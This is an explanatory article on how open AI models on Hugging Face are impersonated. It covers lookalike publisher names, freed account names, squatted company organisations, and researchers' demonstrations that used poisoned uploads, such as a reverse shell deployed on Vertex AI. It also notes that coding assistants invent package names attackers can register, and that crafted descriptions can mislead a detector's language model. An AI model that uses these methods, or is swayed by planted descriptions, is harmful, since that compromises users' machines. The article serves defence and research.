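# Impersonation of trusted AI model families through lookalike names and poisoned uploads

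## How open models are named, downloaded and trusted

Impersonating an AI model family means publishing a model under a name or description that leads people to mistake it for the work of a developer who did not publish it. The practice exploits how open models are distributed. A developer trains a model and puts its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, on a public website, where anyone can download them and run the model on their own machine. Models released this way are called open-weight models. Users request a model by name and often know little else about where the files came from.

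### Families, derivatives and the hub

Developers tend to release models in families. A model family is a line of models from one developer under a shared name, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, together with the derivatives that other people make from those models by further training, editing, merging or compression. The maker of a derivative normally keeps the parent's name and adds a word or two for the change, so a famous name soon appears on models made by many people with no tie to the original developer. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 the site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 derivatives of one type alone, those with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that someone has removed the model's safeguards.

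Hugging Face is the largest model hub, a public website that hosts AI models for download. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), put its size at more than 3 million models and more than 18 million users in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, the 3 September announcement of Nvidia's agreement to buy the hub for about $12.9 billion. The sale was still pending in November, when Stokel-Walker wrote of the hub's "purchase by Nvidia". Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, wrote on 28 October that the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia a key distribution point for AI, and that Nvidia expected to close it in the first half of 2027. The summary of Nvidia's filing of 17 November in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) mentions only an agreement to acquire. Ownership matters for impersonation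 because whoever runs the hub sets the rules for names, scans the uploads and calculates several of the figures users rely on.

Each model on the hub has a repository, a folder that holds its weights, settings, code and description, with their version history. The repository's address has two parts. In EleutherAI/gpt-j-6B, the first part is the namespace, here the account of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The second is the group's name for GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters that it put on the hub in 2021. No two repositories can have the same full address, but any number of publishers can use the same second part. The PoisonGPT demonstration of July 2023 used an edited copy of GPT-J, published under a name nearly identical to EleutherAI's.

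### What one line of code does

Programmers usually fetch a model with Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library, using a call such as `AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("EleutherAI/gpt-j-6B")`. The text in quotation marks is all that the user supplies about the model's identity. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that the library accepts either a folder on the user's own disk or an address on the hub. If there is no such folder, the library looks for the repository at that address on the hub. It does not compare the name with a register of developers or warn that a better-known publisher has a similar one. Small differences in names are easy to miss. The hub now lists the repository as gpt-j-6b, with a lowercase b, while derivatives from its early years still have the capital.

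A repository can change over time, and the library downloads the latest version on the main branch by default, according to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*. The library converts "main" into a commit hash, a long string that identifies one exact state of the repository. It then stores the files under that hash in a local cache, using the layout described in Hugging Face's *Downloading files*. As a precaution, a user can instead request an exact version by giving its full hash, which is known as pinning.

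The weights behind a model's name can change, as they did with GPT-J. An early version of EleutherAI's *gpt-j-6b* held the weights at half precision in a file called pytorch_model.bin. The main branch now holds a later upload under the same file name, at full precision, with the note "correct checkpoint". This was an ordinary correction by the rightful owner, but anyone who ran the same line of code before and after it received different weights.

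The next file is config.json, a small settings file (930 bytes for GPT-J) that includes the number of layers and the vocabulary size. The library uses it to choose the model's architecture, or structure. Hugging Face's *Auto Classes* notes that in many cases the library can also guess the architecture from the model's name or path. The library then builds that structure and fills it with the downloaded weights.

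Those weights can come in several formats, and the choice has consequences for security:

- Pickle is a Python file format, long the usual one for model weights, that can run code when someone opens it.
- Safetensors stores only numbers and descriptions of them, so opening a file runs no code. The security firm Trail of Bits examined the library behind it, and EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports the result.
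- GGUF is a single-file format for running models locally. It holds the weights, the settings and the chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into the text the model reads.

The Transformers library loads safetensors files when a repository has them. In April 2026 the main branch of EleutherAI's *gpt-j-6b* had none, so the line above downloaded a 24.2 GB pickle file, about four bytes for each of the model's six billion parameters. It did not download the two other copies of the same size, for TensorFlow and Flax, or the tokenizer files. The user downloads the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads, with a second call that uses the same name.

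A conversion bot proposed adding a safetensors copy of GPT-J to EleutherAI's *gpt-j-6b* through a pull request, which a repository's owner can accept or ignore. The main branch still lacked that copy in April 2026. An older change to Transformers, *Make using safetensors files automated*, made the library look for such an open pull request whenever a user required safetensors and the main branch had no such file. If the library found one, it loaded the weights from there. A user could therefore request a developer's model and load a file that the developer had never accepted.

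Code can run on the user's machine at two points in this sequence. One is when the user opens a pickle file. *BC-Breaking Change*, a notice from PyTorch, whose software reads these files, describes pickle as "inherently unsafe" because it can import and execute arbitrary functions. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has loaded only weights unless the user turns this restriction off. The other is when the user loads a model that needs remote code, which means Python files in the repository that supply an architecture the library doesn't have built in. GPT-J has no such files, but for models that do, the user must set `trust_remote_code=True`. Hugging Face also advises pinning the version in case the code changes later. It scans every repository on its hub for malware but still tells users to be careful.

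The user now has a working model and has seen, at most, some progress bars. The download doesn't show the description page, the date of the last change, the accounts that uploaded the files, or the hub's list of the functions the pickle file calls. (For GPT-J, that list has four entries, all routinely used to rebuild tables of numbers.) Someone who copied the line from a tutorial may never have looked at the repository.

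### The signs by which people judge a repository

Those who do visit the page find a handful of signs there, and different parties control them.

| Sign | Who controls it | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher name | Whoever registers it first | An account on the hub |
| Verification badge | The hub | The hub's own decision about an organisation |
| Model card | The publisher | A description in the publisher's words, or in someone else's |
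| Likes | Anyone with an account | One click each |
| Downloads | The hub counts; anyone can add to the count | Requests for certain files |
| Trending rank | The hub, by its own formula | Recent activity by users |
| Declared parent | The publisher | A line in the model card's metadata |

The badge is the only one of these that requires the hub itself to judge the publisher, and that judgement covers the account, not the weights.

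The model card, the description page that a publisher writes for a repository, gives a visitor the most to read and is very easy to copy. The repository *gpt j 6b* has GPT-J's card under another account, including the acknowledgements that thank Google for computing power and individual contributors for their help. Nobody is known to have been harmed by it, and it had one download in the month before the hub's count, but it shows that a detailed and truthful-sounding card is no evidence of who uploaded the files. Copying a whole repository takes one command. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a function that duplicates a model on the hub's own servers and squashes its version history, so the copy lacks the original's record of individual changes.

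Download figures on the hub count file requests, although people read them as a number of users. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the servers count every request for certain files, by default config.json, including HEAD requests, which ask for information about a file without fetching it. A thousand downloads may therefore mean a thousand people or one program making repeated requests. For GGUF models, every file counts, so a person who copies a whole repository of them adds several downloads at once. The totals can also go down. A July 2026 reply in the hub's forum, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, advised users to treat a fall as a revision of the counter, since outsiders cannot tell whether a correction or a fault caused it.

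The signs still carry some information when nobody is tampering with them. EleutherAI's repository had about 1,460 likes, a compressed derivative by the group hivemind had 132, and a format conversion by the publisher OWG had one, which is the order one would expect for an original and two offshoots. But a publisher writes some of the signs and strangers can inflate others, so popularity can be faked.

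### What counts as impersonation

From here on, impersonation means that three conditions hold: a publisher borrows the identity of a developer or model family, the repository holds content that the named developer did not publish, and a user relies on the borrowed identity when choosing or running the model. The definition requires neither harm nor a misspelt name, so someone who takes over a developer's genuine address and uploads new files there meets all three conditions.

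An honest derivative is not impersonation, though the margin is sometimes narrow. The compressed model in hivemind's *gpt-j-6B-8bit* contains weights that EleutherAI never released, and people surely download it because they trust GPT-J. But the namespace identifies the true publisher, the suffix indicates the change, and the repository includes the notebook hivemind used to convert the weights. Hivemind credits the original model without presenting its own version as the original. OWG's *gpt-j-6B* is a closer case because it is a conversion to another file format, ONNX, with no suffix, so only the namespace and the model card distinguish it from the original. OWG publishes under its own name, but a hurried user who reads only the second half of the address could still mistake the model for EleutherAI's, which is the kind of mistake an impersonator hopes for.

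Some dangerous models also don't count as impersonation because their publishers are open about who they are. In October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of the open model GLM-5.3 whose maker had described it in its name as "abliterated for offensive cyber". The model may well have been harmful, but hardly anyone would have mistaken it for a release by GLM's developer.

A parody borrows a name and supplies its own content. As long as readers see the joke, nobody relies on the name, so the third condition fails. But if somebody's program automatically loads the parody and runs it as the real model, all three conditions hold, whatever the author intended. This may seem harsh on the author, but intent is usually the hardest thing to establish about an anonymous account. It seems better to leave intent out of the definition and consider it separately, when deciding whether a case of impersonation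 was also an attack.

Whether harmless name squatting counts as impersonation depends on what the squatter uploads. Someone who registers a lookalike of EleutherAI's name and leaves the account empty has published nothing for users to rely on. Someone who uploads an exact copy of GPT-J has borrowed EleutherAI's identity, but the content is what EleutherAI published, so the second condition for impersonation is not met. The squatter can still replace the files later. Because the default download takes the latest version, the new files would reach everyone who has the false name in their code and has not pinned a version. Uploading a different model under the lookalike name is already impersonation, even if that model is harmless.

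In the reverse case, a developer presents another developer's model as its own. Users know who published the files and whom to hold responsible, but they are misled about who made the model. The developer has not used anyone else's identity, so the first condition is not met, and the case is plagiarism or, depending on the terms, breach of licence. A false declaration of descent, in which a publisher uses its own name but lists a famous model as the parent of an unrelated one, is harder to classify. The publisher uses the family's reputation without posing as its developer, and the case counts as impersonation of the family when users choose the model because of its claimed parent.

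## How one name is made to pass for another

An attacker impersonating a developer usually starts with the model's address, since people type it or copy and paste it into code. Either the namespace before the slash or the model name after it can be misleading. Much of the research on misleading names concerns ordinary software packages, which are bundles of reusable code. Programmers download them by name from registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python), where attackers have been publishing malware under misleading names for years.

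### The ways of confusing a name

The best-known method is typosquatting, or registering a name that differs slightly from a trusted one so that people take it for the original. *Beyond Typosquatting* (Neupane and colleagues, 2023) sorted more than 1,200 documented attacks into 13 kinds of confusion and found that many relied on a name's meaning rather than a misspelling. *ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) extended the list to registries such as Hugging Face, whose addresses include a publisher. The table gives the main methods, with software examples from this research. In the last column, EleuterAI and facebook-llama were actually registered, and the other names are hypothetical.

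| Method | Software example | Model example |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped letter | crypto → crypt | EleutherAI → EleuterAI |
| Lookalike character | django → diango | meta-llama → meta-1lama |
| Added word | dateutil → python3-dateutil | Qwen2-7B → Qwen2-7B-official |
| Changed order or punctuation | python-nmap → nmap-python | gpt-j-6b → gptj-6b |
| Impersonation squatting | com.github.scribejava → io.github.leetcrunch | meta-llama → facebook-llama |
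| Compound change | @typescript-eslint/eslint-plugin → @typescript_eslinter/eslint | meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-chat-hf → metallama/Llama2-7b-chat |

Whether a lookalike character works depends on the typeface. 5stars217, a security tester who had used malicious models in authorised attacks, complained in *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (2024) that Hugging Face's typeface made l, 1 and i hard to tell apart. A swap that stands out in a code editor may therefore go unnoticed on the model's page.

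Added words are harder to spot as fake because they look like ordinary naming. Sonatype's *Beyond Typosquatting Attacks* (2026) analyzed 4,309 malicious software packages and found that 91% of those imitating a known name did more than misspell it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Move Past Typosquatting to Realistic Package Impersonation* reports that the most common tactic was adding a suffix, which occurred in 43.6% of cases. Programmers expect a popular project to have plugins and configuration tools, so a package with "plugin" or "config" in its name raises little suspicion. Users of a model hub are just as used to seeing a famous name followed by terms for compression or further training.

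Impersonation squatting keeps the model's name and changes the publisher to one that seems to belong to the real developer. One example is the facebook-llama account. Meta used to be called Facebook, so a user who knows the company's history has more reason to believe the name. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes other organisation names squatted on Hugging Face. In May 2026 the security firm HiddenLayer found a repository posing as OpenAI's openai/privacy-filter and reported it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). "OSS" is a common abbreviation for open-source software, and OpenAI had used it in the name of its gpt-oss models.

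A compound change makes several coordinated edits at once. Jiang and colleagues list it as a separate method because the combined edits evade simple spelling comparisons, but their example comes from npm. They judged that changing both the publisher and the model name on Hugging Face was unlikely to fool anyone, and they had seen no such attack. Their list also includes two methods that matter little for models: registering web domains that resemble those in the addresses of Go language packages, and giving a package the name of a command, such as "help", in case somebody mistypes it.

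### Counting the letters that differ

The usual measure of similarity in spelling is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. A computer works it out by building up from shorter pieces. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of one name and the first j characters of the other. If one piece is empty, the distance is the length of the other piece, so D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Otherwise,

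D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c },

where c is 0 if the two characters at the end are the same and 1 if they differ. The three options correspond to a deletion, an insertion and a substitution (or a free match).

Deleting one letter turns EleutherAI into EleuterAI, so the edit distance is 1. Ignoring capitals, openai and Open-OSS share their first four letters, and changing "ai" to "-oss" takes two substitutions and two insertions, for a distance of 4. The names meta-llama and facebook-llama share an ending, so only "meta" has to change to "facebook". The fewest edits come from keeping the letter e, with three to change "m" to "fac" and four to change "ta" to "book", for a distance of 7.

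| Trusted name | Other name | Edit distance | Status of the other name |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | EleuterAI | 1 | Impersonation |
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-72B | 1 | Genuine model |
| TheBloke | TheBlock | 2 | Suspected impersonation |
| openai | Open-OSS | 4 | Impersonation |
| meta-llama | facebook-llama | 7 | Impersonation |

TheBloke publishes many compressed models. Jiang and colleagues flagged a Mistral model published by TheBlock as a suspicious imitation of a TheBloke model that had 92,000 downloads a month.

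No limit on edit distance separates the impostors in this table from the genuine model. A limit of 2 catches EleuterAI and TheBlock, but it misses Open-OSS and facebook-llama and wrongly flags Qwen2-72B, which Alibaba released. A limit of 7 would catch all four but make the check useless. The distance between two names is never more than the length of the longer one, so the check would flag any two names of seven characters or fewer, such as Google and OpenAI.

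Software registries have the same problem. The scanner in IQT's *pypi-scan*, with its edit-distance limit set at 2, could detect only 27 of 40 known typosquatting attacks on PyPI. It helps to compare download counts as well as spelling, and to treat an obscure package as more suspicious if its name is close to a very popular one. Nesbitt's *typosquatting in package managers* (2025) reports that SpellBound, a 2020 tool of this kind, had a false-positive rate of 0.5% and caught a real attack on npm during its evaluation. But *TypoSmart* (2025), an early draft of the ConfuGuard paper, argued that earlier tools, which raised an alarm about once in every 200 to 1,000 installations, did not meet customers' expectations.

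### Why honest model names look alike

Models are a harder case than packages because their names contain technical information. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *I see models being a whole other thing*, surveyed 108 Hugging Face users and analysed 14,296 model names. The most-downloaded npm packages had names such as chalk, debug and ms, which reveal little about the packages, while popular models had names such as clip-vit-base-patch32. The parts of deberta-base-uncased, for instance, stand for the architecture, the size and a property of the training data.

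Legitimate models in the same family differ by the small edits that a spelling check is meant to catch. One extra digit distinguishes a Qwen2 model with 7 billion parameters from one with 72 billion, and a new version may change only one number. Derivative models also add words to the parent model's name, which resembles the most common trick among malicious packages. Added words are usually harmless in ordinary software too. Nesbitt's *package name prefixes* (2026) found that about a third to two-thirds of the packages in each registry share a first word with at least four others.

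Technical names allow one extra check because software can compare them with the files. The naming study introduced DARA, a tool that tests whether a model's architecture fits its name. It identified the type of model with 94% accuracy. DARA could expose a repository that has Llama in its name but contains a different architecture. It would not detect an edited copy of a genuine GPT-J, since the copy still has GPT-J's architecture. A mismatch also does not prove deceit, because publishers name models differently. Most change a model's name when the architecture changes, but Meta named its translation model nllb after introducing a new tokenizer.

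### A detector that checks more than spelling

ConfuGuard, the detector that Jiang and colleagues built with a security company, works in five steps. It compares names and also uses other information about each package or model.

1. The system keeps a database of names, version histories, licences and maintainers from each registry, and refreshes it weekly.
2. It chooses which names to protect according to popularity. A Hugging Face model qualifies at 1,000 downloads, while a package on npm, PyPI or RubyGems (the registry for the Ruby language) needs 5,000 a week.
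3. It converts each name into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that similar names get similar lists. The researchers started from FastText, an existing tool that works with fragments of words, and trained it further on about 9.1 million package names. For Hugging Face, the publisher and the model each get a separate embedding, which reduces false alarms about similar models from the same publisher.
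4. It searches for protected names close to the one under examination. Two names count as close if their edit distance is at most 2 or the cosine similarity of their embeddings is at least 0.93. For embeddings u and v, cosine similarity is u·v / (|u| |v|), which equals 1 when the two point in the same direction. For names with two parts, the thresholds are 0.99 for the model and 0.9 for the publisher, so a nearly identical model name under a roughly similar publisher comes up. The two closest matches go to the next step.
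5. It checks the metadata against more than a dozen rules and adds up the results, with weights, into a risk score. Shared maintainers, frequent updates and a clearly different purpose point to an honest package. A missing description points the other way. A language model applies the rules that require judgement, such as whether a description suggests malicious intent.

Human analysts then review the alerts. The fifth step reduces false alarms the most, but an attacker can exploit it. Under one rule, a near-copy of a popular package's description and files suggests a harmless fork (a copy made openly for separate development), but under another, a near-identical description suggests deliberate imitation. An impersonator who copies a famous model card could therefore pass one rule and fail the other. The researchers also acknowledge that an attacker might write a description to persuade the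 language model that the package is safe.

The results of *ConfuGuard* changed considerably between drafts. The abstract of the final conference version has the latest figures, which are worse on false alarms than those in the 2025 version.

| | TypoSmart draft | ConfuGuard, 2025 | ConfuGuard, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registries covered | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| False alarms | 70.4% fewer | From 77% to 13% | From 80% to 28% |
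| Results in use | Helped remove 3,658 packages in a month | 301 confirmed threats | 630 confirmed attacks |

Neupane and colleagues' name checker flagged 640,482 packages in which no malware turned up, and the false-alarm figures began with a manual review of a sample of them. *TypoSmart* sampled 665 to learn why honest programmers choose names that look suspicious. The 2025 version of *ConfuGuard* used a sample of 626, of which 601 were still accessible. The researchers judged 464 of those harmless, which gives the 77% figure, and believed the other 137 were squats whose owners had not yet added malware.

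Even after the fall to 13%, almost half of ConfuGuard's alarms in this sample were false. It flagged 72 harmless packages, out of the 543 used to calculate the 13%, and correctly flagged 80 suspected squats. It wrongly cleared another 56 suspected squats. It did better with packages that already contained malware, wrongly clearing 53 of the 443 whose metadata had survived, or about one in eight.

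The embeddings improved detection modestly. On 1,239 real attacks, edit distance detected 80% of the confusing pairs, ordinary FastText 85% and the retrained version 90%. The harmless pairs in this test were random combinations of unrelated names, which are much easier to recognise as harmless than a similar pair such as Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-72B.

Only 63 of the 301 threats that analysts had confirmed by the time of the 2025 version were malware. Another 230 were squats that appeared to be waiting for later use, and the remaining eight were vulnerabilities or other anomalies. A further 37,266 alerts were still under review. False alarms can harm legitimate publishers. The system flagged a package belonging to a customer of the security company, partly because it had no description, and the customer felt that this had damaged its reputation. The company responded with a list of approved organisations.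 More recently, *AgentGuard* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) used several AI agents together on the same test data and reported false-positive rates 9% to 31% lower than those of existing detectors.

Very little of this evidence comes from AI models. The 1,239 attacks and the sample of false alarms all came from npm, PyPI and RubyGems. The database does contain about 1.1 million Hugging Face models, and the researchers report that their name search flagged known cases of impersonation squatting there that earlier methods had missed. They also give individual examples such as TheBlock, but no separate accuracy figures for Hugging Face. Other researchers' counts of squatted models do not show how well this detector works. The method plausibly works on models, but its false-alarm rate may not carry over to a hub where legitimate names are so alike.

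### Names that wait before doing harm

Some attackers publish a clean copy under a squatted name, wait for people to adopt it and then add malware in an update. *TypoSmart* reported that about 14% of confirmed squats did this. The 2025 version of ConfuGuard revised the figure to 32 of 240 packages, or 13.3%, all of them on npm. In each of the 32 cases, the attacker added the malware at least five days after publishing the package.

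The timing is an estimate. The registry had already deleted the packages, so the researchers assumed that the attacker added the malware on the date of the last update before removal. In the TypoSmart data, 28 of the 33 delayed cases waited exactly 13 days, while three others waited 64, 163 and 634 days. So many identical delays suggest that one attacker or one automated campaign was responsible for most of them. If so, the 14% reflects that campaign more than how often attackers in general choose to wait.

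Still, the longer delays show that a clean scan on the day of publication offers limited protection, and this applies to models too. Pinning protects a user who checked the clean version, but not someone who first finds the repository after the change.

### What registries refuse

npm has refused certain confusing names since December 2017. A new name cannot match an existing one once punctuation is removed from both, so nobody can register react_native alongside react-native. In an example from npm's *new package moniker rules*, the registry rejects json-stream as too similar to an existing package, and the publisher uses @ceejbot/json-stream instead. The part after the @ is a scope, a prefix tied to the publisher's account. Checkmarx, a security company, later reported a gap involving older package names that contained capital letters, and npm now rejects all-lowercase imitations of them.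 *TypoSmart* adds that npm uses edit distance to block names deceptively close to popular packages.

PyPI also rejects names at upload. kelaenderkoe reproduces the error message, which gives no reason beyond the name being "too similar to an existing project." PyPI's open-source code removes dots, hyphens and underscores, treats l, i and 1 as the same character and o and 0 as the same character, then looks for an exact match. This catches names that swap in those lookalike characters, but it would not stop EleuterAI or Open-OSS. PyPI's maintainers also tried automatic alerts for new names close to existing ones, but withdrew them because even an edit distance of 2 caught too many legitimate projects with short names.

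AI coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register those names. Comparing new names with existing ones does not help here, because no real package had the name the user is looking for. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) lists 104 names that all five tested models invented, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm.

Some registries also check who is entitled to a publisher name, which is more useful against impersonation squatting. Maven Central, the main registry for Java, uses web domains as publisher names and requires publishers to prove that they control the domain, as Nesbitt's *package management namespaces* (2026) explains. This prevents outsiders from publishing under a company's actual domain, but it did not stop the attack on scribejava in the table above, because the attacker used a different publisher name. On PyPI, staff review requests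 for organisation names and check whether the applicant has a real connection to the brand or project, according to *State of PyPI Organizations*. A reviewer could ask what connection facebook-llama had to Meta. But such reviews take time, and the same discussion put PyPI's paid staff at effectively one person.

In March 2024, 5stars217 wrote that any Hugging Face user, with any email address, could create an organisation under any unused name. 5stars217 had registered names that seemed to belong to real companies, and Hugging Face's system then sent official-looking invitations to those companies' employees. Others found the false organisation and asked to join. The tester gave them permission to upload, and some created repositories there, which the tester could alter. The post recommended requiring a matching company email address and checking new names against popular repositories by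 edit distance. A year later, Jiang and colleagues found that the registries they studied, including Hugging Face, still imposed almost no limits on names beyond a permitted set of characters and a ban on exact duplicates.

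## How a genuine name can end up in other hands

A user can type a model's address exactly as its developer published it and still download somebody else's files. This can happen when a publisher gives up a name and a stranger registers it, or when a stranger was the first to register a company's name on the hub. Checks for lookalike spellings don't help because the spelling is correct.

### Names that become free again

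In 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a problem it called model namespace reuse. When a user or organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the old account name. The new owner can then create repositories with the same names as the old ones, and any program that still contains an old address will download whatever the new owner has put there.

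Unit 42 illustrates this with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images. Other developers build DentalAI/toothfAIry into their diagnostic software. If DentalAI deletes its account, the model disappears too, and software that requests it gets an error, which gives people a reason to investigate and choose another model. But the old address may remain in scripts that nobody has run for months. If an attacker registers DentalAI and uploads a new toothfAIry, those scripts work again, and a user who had blamed the error on an outage may see no reason to look further.

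There is no such warning when a model is transferred. Suppose a company called Dentalligence buys DentalAI and moves the models to its own account. The address becomes Dentalligence/toothfAIry, but Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address, both on its website and in the libraries that programs use. This helps publishers because links they have already shared keep working. Wang, in *How can I share or mirror existing model I uploaded to my organization?*, hesitated to move some models to an organisation's account after sharing links to them, and a reply explained that renamed repositories redirect automatically.

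DentalAI's users therefore keep downloading the right model and have no reason to change their code. The redirect still works when DentalAI's administrators later delete the old account. Then an attacker registers DentalAI and uploads a model called toothfAIry. Because there is now a real repository at the old address, the hub stops redirecting, and the users' code loads the attacker's model without interruption.

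| | Publisher deletes its account | Publisher transfers the model, then deletes its account |
|---|---|---|
| Hub's response before the attack | Error 404 (not found) | Code 307 (redirect) |
| What users notice | The model stops loading | Nothing |
| Sign that the name is exposed | The publisher no longer exists on the hub | The request leads to another publisher, and the old one no longer exists |

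According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, moving a repository between organisations requires admin rights in the old organisation and at least write permission in the new one. Those rules protect the repository, but the attacker in this scenario needs only the name the owner left behind. A publisher can avoid the problem by keeping the old account open, even if it is empty.

### Tests on Google's and Microsoft's clouds

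Cloud companies copy names from Hugging Face into their own catalogues, so a customer can be exposed without visiting Hugging Face. Google's Vertex AI, a service for building and running AI models, has a catalogue called Model Garden from which customers can deploy Hugging Face models. A green check mark beside a model means that Google has verified that the model can be deployed, but it doesn't verify who owns the publisher name today.

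Unit 42 searched this catalogue for models whose publishers had deleted their accounts, and found several that still had the check mark. It registered one of the abandoned publisher names and uploaded a model under the missing model's name. The upload contained a reverse shell, code that connects the victim's machine to the attacker's server and lets the attacker run commands. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the researchers gained access to the environment it ran in. They could have done only limited damage from there, because the model ran in a dedicated container with restricted access to the rest of Google's cloud.

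The same method worked on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's counterpart. The researchers obtained the permissions of the endpoint, the service that runs the model and answers requests, which gave them initial access to the user's Azure environment. Both tests were demonstrations, and the researchers removed the harmful code from both repositories afterward. Unit 42 describes no victims of a real attack.

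Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose publishers have disappeared. It marks them "verification unsuccessful", and customers can no longer deploy them. This should work well against names that have been free for a while. An attacker who registers a name before the next scan might still avoid detection, because the publisher then appears to exist. Unit 42 does not mention a similar change by Microsoft. Unit 42 also found several exposed models on Kaggle, a data science site owned by Google that offers thousands of models from Hugging Face.

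The researchers also searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code, for projects that download models from Hugging Face. They extracted the model names and checked whether each publisher's name was free to register. Thousands of repositories contained at least one model name whose publisher's name was available, including well-known projects with many stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. Some of these models were defaults, used when a user doesn't specify a model. Unit 42 gives no exact count and does not say how often people run the affected code, so its figure doesn't show how many users would have loaded a malicious model.

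It advises developers to search their own code for such references, including in comments and default settings, and to keep vetted copies of important models in storage they control. Pinning a model to the original version's hash also protects them, because the attacker cannot put different files under that hash.

### AI Jacking and the rule on freed names

The idea dates to at least October 2023, when Security Boulevard's *Legit Discovers “AI Jacking” Vulnerability in Popular Hugging Face AI Platform* (2023) described it as a variant of RepoJacking, a similar attack on source code repositories. The security company Legit Security, which discovered it, focused on renamed accounts. Its researchers renamed a test account from high-rep-account to new-high-rep-account, confirmed that the hub redirected requests, and then found that they could register the old name from another account.

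To find real accounts with the same weakness, the researchers needed a list of names that had once existed. Hugging Face has no public archive of these, so they used old copies of its model listings from the Wayback Machine, which stores past versions of websites. They requested every model on those lists and looked for redirects that came from a renamed account. They found tens of vulnerable accounts and suspected there were many more, since the Wayback Machine had not saved every page.

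One of the names was sberbank-ai, which Legit Security took over after the owner renamed the account ai-forever. The account's models had more than 250,000 downloads in total. According to The Information, a technology news site, Legit Security believed the test proved that hundreds of thousands of developers' apps could quickly be corrupted. The download figure doesn't support that number, because one app can account for many downloads and only apps that still used the old name would have received an attacker's files.

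Hugging Face replied that it already retired the old names of its most popular models and datasets automatically. But it had not retired sberbank-ai, and added that name to its blocklist by hand only after Legit Security reported it. The automatic system may have missed the name because the downloads were spread over several models, none popular enough on its own. Legit Security had recommended a retirement system like GitHub's, but received no further reply about whether Hugging Face had improved its own.

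The rule does not appear to have changed since. In 2025 Unit 42 could still register abandoned names, including two whose models were offered in major cloud catalogues. It discussed the problem with Hugging Face, Google and Microsoft and concluded that the risk remained. The late May and June 2026 entries in Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) cover new search filters and new account types for automated work, but contain nothing about freed names. The later entries available in November contain nothing about them either. Hugging Face could have extended its blocklist without announcing it, and outsiders would find out only by trying to register a retired name.

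A stricter rule would permanently block deleted names, which would prevent namespace reuse altogether. In *Cannot create organization using a deleted user name*, Luigi describes deleting a personal account on Docker Hub, a site for sharing packaged software, to reuse its name for an organisation. The site rejected the name with a message that an organisation of that name already existed, which Luigi took for a bug. A permanent block would also stop people like Luigi from reusing their own names for legitimate reasons.

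### Company accounts that the company does not control

If a company has never used Hugging Face, a stranger can register its name first, as the tester 5stars217 did with the names of real companies. The tester called this method "organization confusion" and considered it the most effective way of getting malicious models in front of people. Once employees join the false organisation and upload their own models, its owner can add malware to a model that their colleagues already trust.

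Unlike in the usual impersonation, the attacker doesn't have to write a convincing description or build a plausible model, because a real employee supplies both. The attacker may also gain access to models the company meant to keep private. The post doesn't give the number of companies or employees involved, so it shows that the method works but not how often.

The method relies on ordinary features of the hub. According to Hugging Face's *Managing organizations*, an organisation's administrators can send invitations in bulk and let people request membership from its public page. 5stars217 proposed requiring a company email address from whoever creates the organisation and showing which user sent each invitation. Hugging Face could also look for one person using several accounts in the same session. 5stars217 and colleagues had often been careless about keeping their false organisations separate,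 and had seen real attackers make the same mistake.

A case from May 2025 suggests that Hugging Face was still correcting such problems on request. Christian Kastner, a contributor to Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used operating system, noticed that somebody already had the name "debian" on the hub. Kastner (2025) told other contributors, in *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*, that users with a debian.org email address should have been able to join an organisation linked to that domain. Kastner could not join, and concluded that the account was not linked to the domain.

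After contacting Hugging Face, Kastner set up a temporary organisation called DebianOrg as a step towards claiming the name. Kastner later reported that Hugging Face had transferred "debian" to the project and that the hub had automatically added another user who had a debian.org address. Nothing in the messages suggests that the previous holder had bad intentions. But the account had used Debian's name without any proof of a connection to the project, and the correction began only because a contributor happened to notice.

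In 2024, Protect AI found squatted accounts for several large companies, including Visa, SpaceX, Hyatt, Ericsson, T-Mobile and 23andMe. Several of the accounts it found hosted models containing malicious code. Some accounts of this kind may have belonged to testers. 5stars217 recognised some of their own payloads in published articles about malicious models and believed that many such uploads at the time came from security researchers.

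### What the verified badge proves

Hugging Face's main defence against false company accounts is a "Verified" badge on an organisation's page. According to Hugging Face's *Advanced Security*, as it stood in April 2026, an organisation needs a paid Team or Enterprise plan and a verified domain name, meaning a web address it has shown to be its own, to get the badge. It must then turn on a setting that requires an administrator to approve new users whose email addresses match that domain. Without this setting, a matching address is enough to join.

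The badge connects an account to a web address. This helps against the squatters 5stars217 described, who could not have verified a domain belonging to the company they were imitating. But the badge is not evidence about the account's models. The *Aodocs* page on Hugging Face shows the word "Verified" beside the company's web address, although the account has one member and no public models. An impersonator could also, in principle, buy a lookalike domain, pay for a plan and obtain a badge for that domain. To notice this, a user would have to read the address beside the badge and know which domain the real developer uses.

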